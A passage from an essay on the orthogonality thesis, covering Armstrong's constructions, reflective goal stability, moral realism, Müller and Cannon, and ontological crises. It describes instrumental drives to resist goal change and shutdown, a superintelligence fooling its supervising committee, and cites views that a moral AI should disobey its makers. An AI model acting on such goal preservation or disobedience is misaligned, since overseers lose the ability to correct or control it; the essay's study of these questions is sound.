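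The list is less damaging to the critic than it looks because, as Armstrong himself says, the later claims follow from the first. A critic who accepts the first is therefore not taking on six further improbabilities. If an efficient agent with goal G is impossible, failing to design one in a million years is no more surprising than failing to find the largest prime number in that time. The critic also needs the claims to be true for only some goals, while a reader is likely to test them on an easy goal such as making paperclips.

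A critic could even reject the claim about a society achieving G, because a society that works towards G under threat has it only as an instrumental goal, so its success would not show that anything could want G for its own sake. The list is still useful, because anyone who thinks that no agent could have making paperclips as its final goal would have to explain why every one of these methods fails.

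For human-level AIs, Armstrong begins with the goals people have already had, including those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. He argues that people able to build a human-level AI could give it a goal similar to any of these, most obviously by digitally copying the mind of someone who had that goal. They could then alter the copy. Armstrong imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and suggests replacing "saving lives" in her mind with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is more speculative. It assumes that her obsession would survive the loss of everything that made saving lives matter to her.

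For superintelligence, Armstrong considers an Oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions about the world accurately. Someone could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask what various actions would lead to, then choose the one that served G best. Armstrong concludes that the combination would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also say that nobody can build an Oracle. This goes slightly too far, because a human-level AI may not think of the cleverest plans to ask about, and the combination would then be less capable than a single mind that searched for plans itself. Even so, it might be far more capable than any human, and it could have an enormous range of goals.

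Armstrong suggests other ways to redirect a superintelligence. A committee of human-level AIs could supervise it, though he concedes that this would fail if it were intelligent enough to fool any committee. Alternatively, a benevolent AI could agree to work towards G for one day in return for something very good afterwards. Its makers could switch it off at the end of the day without keeping their side of the agreement, then start a new copy the next morning. Someone who denies the thesis has to claim that neither these methods nor any others that people or human-level AIs might invent would work. That claim is hard to defend for anyone who denies that superintelligences could have large categories of goals, but someone who expects trouble with only a few unusual goals could accept most of Armstrong's methods.

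### Why an agent would keep its goal

The argument from reflective stability is meant to show that agents with strange goals would keep those goals even after becoming intelligent enough to think about them. If such agents gave up their goals at that point, the constructions above would be of little practical interest.

Yudkowsky uses Gandhi to illustrate why an agent would keep its goals. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he expects that he would murder people if he took it. The argument assumes that an agent judges a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by the expected consequences. It judges those consequences by the goals it has now. With different goals, it would usually do less to achieve its present ones, so an agent that can foresee this will usually refuse to change.

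Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 10,000 if it rewrites itself to treat patients. It keeps its goal, because it judges the choice only by how many paperclips would be made, regardless of how many patients it would cure. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would have this incentive to preserve their goals almost whatever those goals were. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four subgoals that he expected of any efficient goal-directed system: protecting its goal from change, improving itself, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down.

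Armstrong also applies the argument to designers. People or AIs who wanted to build a superintelligence with goal G would try to keep its goals from drifting, since drift would make them less likely to get what they wanted. If their own goals were immoral, they would try to build a machine that did not care about morality. Some people expect a superintelligence's goals to escape its makers' control, and Armstrong asks why they assume that different machines would end up with the same few goals. Accidents and faulty programming could just as easily produce a wider variety of goals than anyone intended.

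Yudkowsky considers the objection that this kind of argument proves too much, because it would make every belief stable too. Someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to become someone who thinks it is blue, because they expect that their future self would be wrong. He answers that an agent with beliefs about the sky also has reason to look at it. The agent knows that its sensors would give different readings in different worlds, so it will want to change its mind according to what they show. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to make that desire depend on a sensor reading, because it wouldn't expect doing so to produce more paperclips.

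Geraschenko's better objection is that an agent may try to preserve its goals but be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might want to keep them and so remain weak. A paperclip maximizer that wants to improve itself has to build a more capable version and make sure it still wants paperclips, and wanting to succeed doesn't make this easier. Yudkowsky also accepts that people could build agents whose apparent goals shift as they become more intelligent.

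The same calculation can favour a change of goal. If someone could guarantee the maximizer ten million paperclips in return for becoming a doctor, it should accept, because ten million is more than a million. Reflective stability is therefore a strong tendency in agents that plan with a fixed utility function and can predict the effects of rewriting it. The argument applies much less to other kinds of agents.

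### Goals that no agent could pursue

Some goals cannot guide an agent's choices, however intelligent the agent is. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent wants the number of apples to be both even and odd. It would give every possible outcome a utility of zero, so it would have no reason to prefer one plan over another. Even if Armstrong is right that an agent can have such a goal, the agent's behaviour would not reveal it.

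Yudkowsky gives an example of a goal that is consistent but hopeless. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any digital file into a string of 512 ones and zeros, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows how to work backwards from a desired hash to a file. In the example, an agent wants the hash of a complete description of the universe to be all zeros as often as possible. Each new state of the universe would have roughly one chance in 10^154 of producing that hash, and the agent would have no practical way to improve the odds.

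Yudkowsky does not count this as an exception to the thesis, because people could not achieve the goal even if they were paid to. He also excludes goals that dictate how an agent thinks, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

No utility function U can represent Geraschenko's circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). U(A) would have to be greater than U(B), U(B) greater than U(C), and U(C) greater than U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself. An agent with these preferences is also easy to exploit. If it has A, it will pay a penny to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A, which leaves it with A again and three pennies poorer.

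Geraschenko disputes the argument that almost any goal must belong to some mind because there are so many possible minds. He points out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorisations. He expects similar theorems about goals, but neither he nor Yudkowsky names a simple and consistent goal that such a theorem would rule out.

Geraschenko also asks about goals that depend on mistaken or vague ideas. An agent might want to maximise phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed burning things give off. Paperclips do exist, but an agent that maximises them might learn that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together and have to decide whether that counts as a paperclip. Yudkowsky thinks the two goals raise the same problem, which implies that a designer who writes "maximise paperclips" may not have fully specified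 a goal, because the agent could later understand the world in ways the designer did not anticipate.

A clearly defined goal can also have no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. They exclude such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous. No agent could pursue this goal perfectly, but a very capable one could still do well, for example by pressing at step 1,000.

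An agent could also pursue some goals that designers cannot express in the usual way. In reinforcement learning, the standard reward function is "Markov", which means that the reward at each step depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward function can express.

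One goal that a Markov reward can't express is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward depends only on the robot's square and its next move. To make "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west" equally good and better than everything else, the reward function would have to make all four moves equally good in every square the robot might reach, so a robot that zigzagged would do just as well.

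In a simplified version of another of their examples, an agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and in each it can press a red or a blue button. Its task is to press red in one room and blue in the other. Suppose the two acceptable policies, red–blue and blue–red, earn 10 each. The policies red–red and blue–blue use the same four combinations of room and button between them, so together they must also earn 20. At least one of them must therefore earn 10 or more, so the reward function cannot rank both below the acceptable policies.

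Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly all of their tests included sets that no reward function could express. Reward functions could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less similar to each other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues' proofs rely on counterexamples and do not give general conditions for when a reward function can express a task.

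Abel and colleagues deliberately left out rewards that depend on an agent's history, and including them removes the problem in both examples. If the robot's state recorded the direction of its last move, a Markov reward function could reward it for repeating that move. The expected-utility formula can also express the task, because an outcome o can be a whole history, and U can assign 1 to every history in which the robot never turns and 0 to the rest. The result therefore limits a common way of specifying goals, and Armstrong's use of reward signals if the rewards have to take that form, but it does not rule out an agent that wants to keep moving in a straight line.

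## Whether a very intelligent agent would discover what is right and do it

Armstrong and Yudkowsky leave the choice of an agent's goal to whoever designs it. A natural objection is that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth killing for. The young Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1997. In full, the argument has four premises:

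1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn these truths.
3. An agent that learns them has some motive to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs the agent's other motives.

If all four are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent will do what is right. It could still make paperclips when doing so wasn't wrong, but it would not take people apart for their atoms unless that were right. The possibility claim would then be false for every goal that leads a superintelligence to do wrong.

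The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits the argument to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines moral realism as one of four possible weak points in the theory that combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. Dung's version concludes that a superintelligence would have a motive to act morally. But other motives could outweigh it, so the argument also needs the premise that they would not.

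### Who accepts the premises

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has at least some motive to do it, while 45% leaned against it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor part in current debates.

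*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay that defends an informal version of the argument, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%. If the essayist doubts the thesis only because of this argument, the other three premises must have a joint probability of about 59%, assuming realism is true (0.5 ÷ 0.85). That is about 84% each, which is high for claims that specialists disagree about.

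The essayist also offers a wager similar to Yudkowsky's 1997 argument. If moral realism is false, then perhaps nothing matters, and it would not be bad if everyone died. A commenter answers that someone can think morality depends on human minds and still not want humanity to die out. The wager is also about whether people should worry, and it would not make an AI benevolent if realism is false.

### Learning moral truths

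The essay compares moral knowledge with mathematics. An AI that could take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there are no married bachelors, though it could not learn either by observation. The essayist expects it to work out moral facts in the same way. Nobody would expect a brilliant reasoner to be wrong only about evolution, though such a reasoner is imaginable. The essayist thinks it similarly unlikely that a brilliant paperclip maximizer would be wrong only about morality.

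The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses the same comparison more cautiously. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all accept a correct proof. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. She claims no more than this because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

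One of the essay's readers objects that mathematicians reason from axioms. They once assumed that two lines parallel to a third line must be parallel to each other, but later found consistent geometries in which this is false. Humans may similarly be assuming that conscious life has value, and a mind that began with other assumptions might build an equally coherent morality.

Mathematicians agree about what follows from each set of axioms, and physicists can take measurements to find out which geometry fits real space. But nobody knows of a measurement that would identify the right morality. So even if moral realism is true, a superintelligence might work out the consequences of every set of moral assumptions and still be unable to tell which set is true.

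Bostrom answers the argument from moral knowledge by saying that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent might not acquire any belief that motivates by itself. Fully understanding moral facts might require some faculty that an agent doesn't need for prediction or planning. Similarly, someone with no sense of smell can learn the chemistry of coffee and predict which cup people will prefer without knowing what coffee smells like.

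Against this, Dung describes a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other. Railton draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would have such abilities, so his suggestion threatens the no-extra-difficulty claim more than the possibility claim. Dung answers that moral ability would not be enough to make an AI act morally, since a paperclip maximizer might write excellent ethics papers and have no wish to follow their advice.

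### Irrational but not unintelligent

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has made no factual mistake. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. The essay follows Parfit in calling the man's preference irrational, and claims that a vastly intelligent being would give it up and would lose interest in paperclips for the same reason.

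Bostrom holds that a man who is indifferent to Tuesdays could still be highly intelligent. The essayist disagrees, arguing that skill at choosing means is only one part of rationality, and that we have no more reason to expect an AI to have only that part than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. But an agent that could not reason about black holes would make false predictions about the sky, whereas the man's indifference does not make any of his predictions false. A process that improved his predictions therefore need not remove it.

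Whether his indifference makes him a bad planner depends on his goal. Suppose the operation would cause ten units of pain on Tuesday or one unit on Wednesday. Choosing Tuesday is a serious planning error if he wants as little pain as possible over his whole life, but it is the correct choice if he only wants as little pain as possible on days other than Tuesday.

The philosopher Sharon Street describes a practical difficulty for such a person. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that Hortense is a bad planner by Bostrom's standard, since Bostrom thinks agents normally have reason to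 keep their goals stable, and hers seem to change twice a week.

Hortense's trouble comes from this change, not from the strangeness of what she wants. A paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day. Street herself argues that a person who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could be coherent. She imagines someone who, because of an odd evolutionary history, still feels pain on Tuesdays but does not mind it. Petersen accepts that this person could be coherent.

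### From knowing to caring

In philosophy, an amoralist is someone who understands morality very well but has no inclination to act on it. Psychopaths may be real examples, and one of the essay's critics points to them as people who know what others expect and ignore it. A strong internalist says that an amoralist does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong. On this view, the amoralist may use the word "wrong" without meaning it or may lack the concept.

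Dung argues that internalism therefore offers no protection against a dangerous AI. It defines what counts as a moral judgement but does not predict what moral judgements cause. Similarly, defining a sincere promise as one that the speaker intends to keep would not make anyone more honest. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

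This reply shows that "learning moral truths" is ambiguous in the argument from moral knowledge. It could mean becoming able to answer moral questions correctly. High intelligence may well bring that ability, but internalism does not guarantee that an agent who has it will be motivated to act on the answers. The phrase could also mean coming to make sincere moral judgements. Internalism does guarantee a motive in that case, but a proponent of the argument still has to show that intelligence would produce such judgements.

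Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. A realist could instead claim that grasping a moral truth causes a new motive in any mind. This claim goes well beyond internalism, and Hume would have denied it.

Bostrom adds that some very intelligent systems might have nothing like human beliefs and desires, so a theory of how human beliefs produce motives might not apply to them. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion, finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as resembling a belief. Any system that predicts well presumably stores information about the world, which is much of what beliefs do. This makes Bostrom's suggestion hard to rely on, though the stored information might still affect the system's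 behaviour very differently from how beliefs affect human behaviour. The contributor has some sympathy with the idea that moral beliefs motivate action, but thinks the uncertainty and potential danger are reasons to act as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

Even if Bostrom is right that an agent could lack full moral understanding, self-motivating moral truths might still rule out much of the range of goals. A superintelligence that wanted to turn people into paperclips would expect them to resist, so it would need to predict their behaviour. People act partly on their moral views. If those views follow the moral truths closely enough, an agent might have to grasp the truths to predict people accurately, and grasping them would give it a motive not to harm anyone. If the argument works, the only harmful agents still possible would be those whose effects people would not notice, or would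 notice too late, and those powerful enough to ignore human resistance.

The argument's weak step is the move from predicting people to grasping moral truths. A historian can work out how a medieval army would react to an eclipse by learning what the soldiers believed about omens, without believing in omens herself. An AI could likewise treat human moral beliefs as facts about humans, whether or not the beliefs are true.

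### The aliens who care about prime numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book includes a story about birdlike aliens who evolved to feel that a nest is "correct" only if it contains a prime number of stones. In a dialogue that continues the story on the If Anyone Builds It website, one bird hopes that other intelligent species would eventually realise what they were missing, since an advanced civilisation could put the right number of stones in its nests with almost no effort. Another bird answers that other species would give this no priority at all, rather than a low one. She compares it to humour, saying that an alien could learn to calculate which jokes the birds find funny without enjoying them.

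The second bird says there is no "cosmic measuring stick" for humour, and that the question of which nests are correct comes from her species' own nature. If morality is like this, moral realism is false. But moral realists reject the comparison, and the dialogue assumes it without arguing for it.

The example works better against the idea that moral truths motivate everyone who learns them. Thirteen is prime whatever birds or people are like. Humans know that nine is not prime, but they don't mind finding nine stones in a nest. Any intelligent species could discover these facts, but they motivate only the birds, who already care about them.

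The same page describes a superintelligence that wants to make tiny titanium cubes. It might do very well on a written ethics exam, but it would choose the actions it expected to produce the most cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might be moved by an argument that their own values are wrong, because people have preferences about their preferences. The cube-maker has no such preference for an argument to appeal to.

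A realist who rejects internalism can agree with all of this. A realist who accepts internalism will say that moral truths differ from arithmetic because nobody can sincerely accept them and remain indifferent. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that the cube-maker would be indifferent, but they do not argue against this form of realism. Dung's reply is more useful here because it allows for the cube-maker even if strong internalism is true.

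### Whether the moral motive would win

An agent might learn moral truths, acquire a motive to act on them and still do something terrible. Bostrom points out that its standing desires might be strong enough to override that motive.

Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and each human death at −1,000. It could build a factory that would make a million extra paperclips and kill 100 people. The deaths count for −100,000, so it builds the factory. To refuse, it would have to value each death at worse than −10,000. If killing all eight billion people would yield 10²⁰ extra paperclips, it would have to value each death at worse than −12.5 billion. With fixed weights, a large enough number of paperclips always outweighs the deaths. To prevent the killing in every such case, the agent's moral motive would have to grow with the stakes or act as a prohibition that no number of paperclips can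 outweigh.

The essay makes two replies to Bostrom. The first is that developers train AIs instead of writing desires into them directly, but this concerns the agents people are likely to build, not the agents that could exist. The second is that reflection can defeat even a strong desire, as when people who condemned a harmless act only out of disgust stop condemning it. The essayist thinks an AI that experienced pleasure could likewise come to see it as more worth pursuing than paperclips. But people who overcome their disgust usually care about something else too, such as fairness or other people's happiness, so the example does not show that reflection could defeat an agent's only final goal.

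Sekatskaya gives a different reason to doubt that moral knowledge would determine what an agent does. A free agent can recognise a moral obligation and still violate it, whereas nobody can break a physical law. Praising or blaming an agent would make no sense if it couldn't violate its obligations. She still expects a genuine moral agent to follow objective moral values, if there are any.

An agent that discovered what is right and did it might not do what its designers want. Sekatskaya says it would be obliged to disobey instructions that conflicted with morality, and she thinks one likely conflict is over treating the AI itself as a mere tool. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might even cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and he thinks people probably ought not to resist in that case. The essay takes a similar view.

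### Whether education makes people better

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if intelligence and goals are independent in practice, then education makes people better at getting what they want but cannot improve what they want. It would then be good to educate people who share one's values and dangerous to educate anyone else. Aaronson believes that education has also improved people's goals, by widening their sympathies and helping bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He therefore rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

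He accepts the possibility claim and agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that such a large gap between intelligence and goals usually takes some effort to produce. A paperclip maximizer would have mastered moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, but would never use it to question its goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

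A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that knowledge improves people because most of them already have some moral goals. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same thing may not. On this account, someone can accept the thesis and still value education, because it helps people see how to act on the sympathies they already have.

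The two explanations are not easy to tell apart in historical cases. A reader who turned against slavery after reading a former slave's memoir may have acquired a new final goal, or applied an old concern for suffering to people she had previously ignored. Either would be moral improvement, but only the first would show that knowledge can change what someone ultimately wants. Even that would be evidence about humans, who have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and it might not apply to other agents.

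Aaronson also calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the thesis. He argues that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted more thoughtful people, while most of the academics who supported the Nazis were mediocre. But many of the scientists he lists on the Allied side were Jewish and could not have worked for Germany whatever they thought of its goals. Stalin's Soviet Union was also one of the Allies. The war may show that a government loses talent when it persecutes people, but it is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals.

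### Learning a vague goal from its designers

Petersen's argument for an ethical superintelligence does not depend on moral realism. He begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what "maximise paperclips" means. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips that are too small or flimsy to hold paper, that exist only in a computer simulation, or that nobody will ever be able to use. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the AI would have to learn the details of its goal.

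Petersen proposes that an agent can revise its final goal by seeking coherence, which means adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together. For example, an agent whose goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict somehow. The standard the agent uses to judge whether a new version of its final goal is better may seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's answer is that coherence guides the choice without being a further thing to produce, as paperclips are.

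He then argues that this process would lead the agent to consider other people's goals:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so an AI has no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant with the same goal.
3. The AI is related to its designers in much the same way as its descendants are related to it, so it should look to the designers' intentions when working out its own goal.
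4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's goals, again without a sharp line.
5. The AI will therefore try to make everyone's goals fit together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

An AI that reasoned this way would ask why people wanted paperclips and would probably conclude that they wanted useful ones. Petersen admits that the whole chain is less likely than any one of its steps, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows for an exception, since an AI might not need to learn anything more about its goal if someone could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size.

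Petersen's argument is least convincing when it moves from an AI's descendants to its designers. An AI has a reason to give its descendants its own goal, because they will then produce more of what it wants. It has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. A woman who learns that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm may fully understand their wishes and still choose another career. Designers' intentions might help an AI interpret a vague instruction if it already wanted to do what they meant, but Petersen's argument requires coherence to make the AI want this.

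A coherent agent may also have very bad goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen expects an AI's beliefs about copying and identity to lead it away from such a goal, but a coherent Caligula could accept that there is no sharp line between himself and others and want everyone to suffer, himself included.

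## Whether intelligence includes the power to revise goals

A person can doubt the orthogonality thesis without believing in moral truths. People sometimes think about a goal and give it up, and a mind that could never do this might seem too limited to count as superintelligent. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this thought to attack the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. In outline, the argument is:

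1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore a threat to humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities, each at a higher level. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and thinking about what to want is presumably one of those domains. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion does not follow if the term changes meaning between the premises.

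They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and change them, and a mind that far surpasses humans could presumably do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is not a threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it would play better with more computers.

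Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame" and illustrate it with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could widen its frame this far would stop before questioning its own goal.

A general who gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war has revised only an instrumental goal, without questioning her goal of winning the war. A chess program that seized computers to improve its play would likewise be serving the goal it already had.

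### Being able to question a goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, though he is unsure how often it would. He doubts that this would often lead it to change the goal, because a paperclip maximizer, for example, would judge a proposal to switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips the switch would produce. This is the argument from reflective stability again, used here to distinguish the ability to revise a goal from a motive to do so.

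Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. They complain that people who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it cannot win if it is turned off, but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them or that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström answers that the program could consider all these ideas but would accept only the true ones, just as greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program values only winning at Go, killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if it doesn't change the number of wins, so a highly intelligent program would reject the claim that the utility is negative.

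This answer takes "negative utility" to mean negative for the agent. Müller and Cannon could reply that they mean bad from any point of view, but then their objection would depend on moral truths after all. Other thoughts on their list are at least partly factual, such as the thought that world domination might cause suffering. The Go program could accept this and use it to predict who would resist.

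The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure of value. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, because it would have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals. The reply also lets a defender of the thesis explain away any change of goal by saying the agent's real goal was different all along. This difficulty is smaller for a machine with an explicit utility function, because its makers can read the function before the machine starts to reflect.

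The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people do revise their goals. They argue that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal. Häggström suggests that people are flexible partly because they don't know what their final goals are, so they try out several. The sand-counter probably also wants friends, rest and respect, and can judge the counting by how well it fits with these. An AI with a similar mix of wants might change its goals as much as people do.

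Häggström's reply therefore works best for agents with one clear goal. Müller and Cannon do not claim that such agents are impossible, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage. Their objection does not refute the possibility claim for intelligence in the narrow sense, but it raises a fair doubt about whether a mind with only that kind of intelligence could take over the world.

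### When the world turns out not to contain paperclips

Even one clear goal may become unclear as an agent learns more. An agent makes predictions using a world-model, an account of what exists and how it behaves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to things in their world-models. If such an agent adopts a new world-model that lacks those things, it has what de Blanc calls an "ontological crisis" (an ontology is an account of what exists). It cannot plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

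Suppose a paperclip maximizer begins with a world-model that is a list of solid objects, each with a material, a shape and a position. Its utility function counts the objects on the list that are pieces of wire bent into the right shape. The agent then studies physics and finds that it can predict the world better by describing it as quantum fields, which extend through all of space and whose disturbances are particles. The new model contains no list of objects, so the utility function has nothing to count and gives every outcome a utility of zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

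Its behaviour could be stranger if it still gave the old kind of world a tiny probability. *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial on this problem, describes a machine that wants diamonds, which its makers defined in terms of indivisible carbon atoms. When the machine discovers that atoms have parts, it cares only about the remote possibility that its quantum world is a simulation running on a giant computer made of indivisible atoms.

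The paperclip maximizer might similarly think there is a one-in-a-million chance that everything it can see is a simulation, running on a computer in a world of solid objects. Building a paperclip factory is now worthless to it, because neither field patterns nor simulated clips are solid objects. But suppose that, if the computer exists, a message has a 1% chance of persuading its operators to make 1,000 solid paperclips. Sending the message then yields an expected 0.000001 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.00001 paperclips. This is more than zero, so the agent leaves its factory idle and tries to contact the operators.

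To go on making ordinary paperclips, the agent needs a way to translate its goal. De Blanc proposes a function φ that matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or with several old states that each have some probability. The utility of a new state s is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

where t is a state of the old model and φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. For the maximizer, φ would match a pattern of fields that behaves like a bent steel wire with the old object "paperclip".

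De Blanc tested a method of finding φ on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the translation between the old and new models that made their predictions match as closely as possible in both directions. The best result from ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new central square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

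The same translation gives a less obvious result for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, it would now value the fourth of the five squares at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5. Its original goal does not determine whether the middle square should be worth half as much as the fourth, nothing, or the same amount. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it requires too much computation for large world-models.

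A realistic agent would face many such choices. *Ontology identification* discusses whether a machine that learned to want diamonds before it knew about neutrons should count diamonds made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The tutorial compares the machine's problem to that of people who had always divided the world into persons and things and then discovered chimpanzees. The agent can settle each case and have a definite goal again, but its makers may not have intended that goal.

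### Whether goals must drift

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), the writer William Gillis argues that people survive ontological crises because their goals are not fixed. He thinks a human mind holds many perspectives at once. A person may consider a disturbing discovery when tired, when rested and while imagining a friend's opinion, and each of these slightly different selves adjusts to it differently. When the perspectives merge again, the person's values have shifted.

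Gillis reasons that if this is the only way through an ontological crisis, the goals of any mind capable of science will drift. A maximizer that rigidly kept its goal of making paperclips could not do the science it would need to understand and defeat humans, so people would notice it and destroy it in time. Gillis admits that this is little comfort, since an AI could still become dangerous after its goal had drifted.

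His conclusion depends on that "if". He gives a plausible account of how people cope but does not rule out that another kind of mind could manage differently. He also gives protein folding as an example of the pioneering science that a dangerous AI would have to do. In 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, a program trained towards a fixed objective, could predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately. This does not refute Gillis, because AlphaFold never had to replace its whole picture of the world, but some impressive science evidently requires no such crisis.

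The main alternative to drift is translation, which people also use. The Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair because the universe contains no real warmth. Or they might decide that this motion is warmth, just as a sock made entirely of threads is still a sock, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. The article recommends the latter response as the default. By the same reasoning, a maximizer could accept that some patterns of quantum fields are paperclips.

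However, the article concedes that an agent that stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as one that came to value the motion of particles. Its argument is aimed at readers who are still undecided and would rather not end up valuing nothing. A machine whose utility function gives zero everywhere is not undecided, so someone would have to provide the translation before the crisis. The machine might do this itself, because while it still believes in solid objects, it can foresee that a later version that cannot recognise paperclips will probably make fewer of them.

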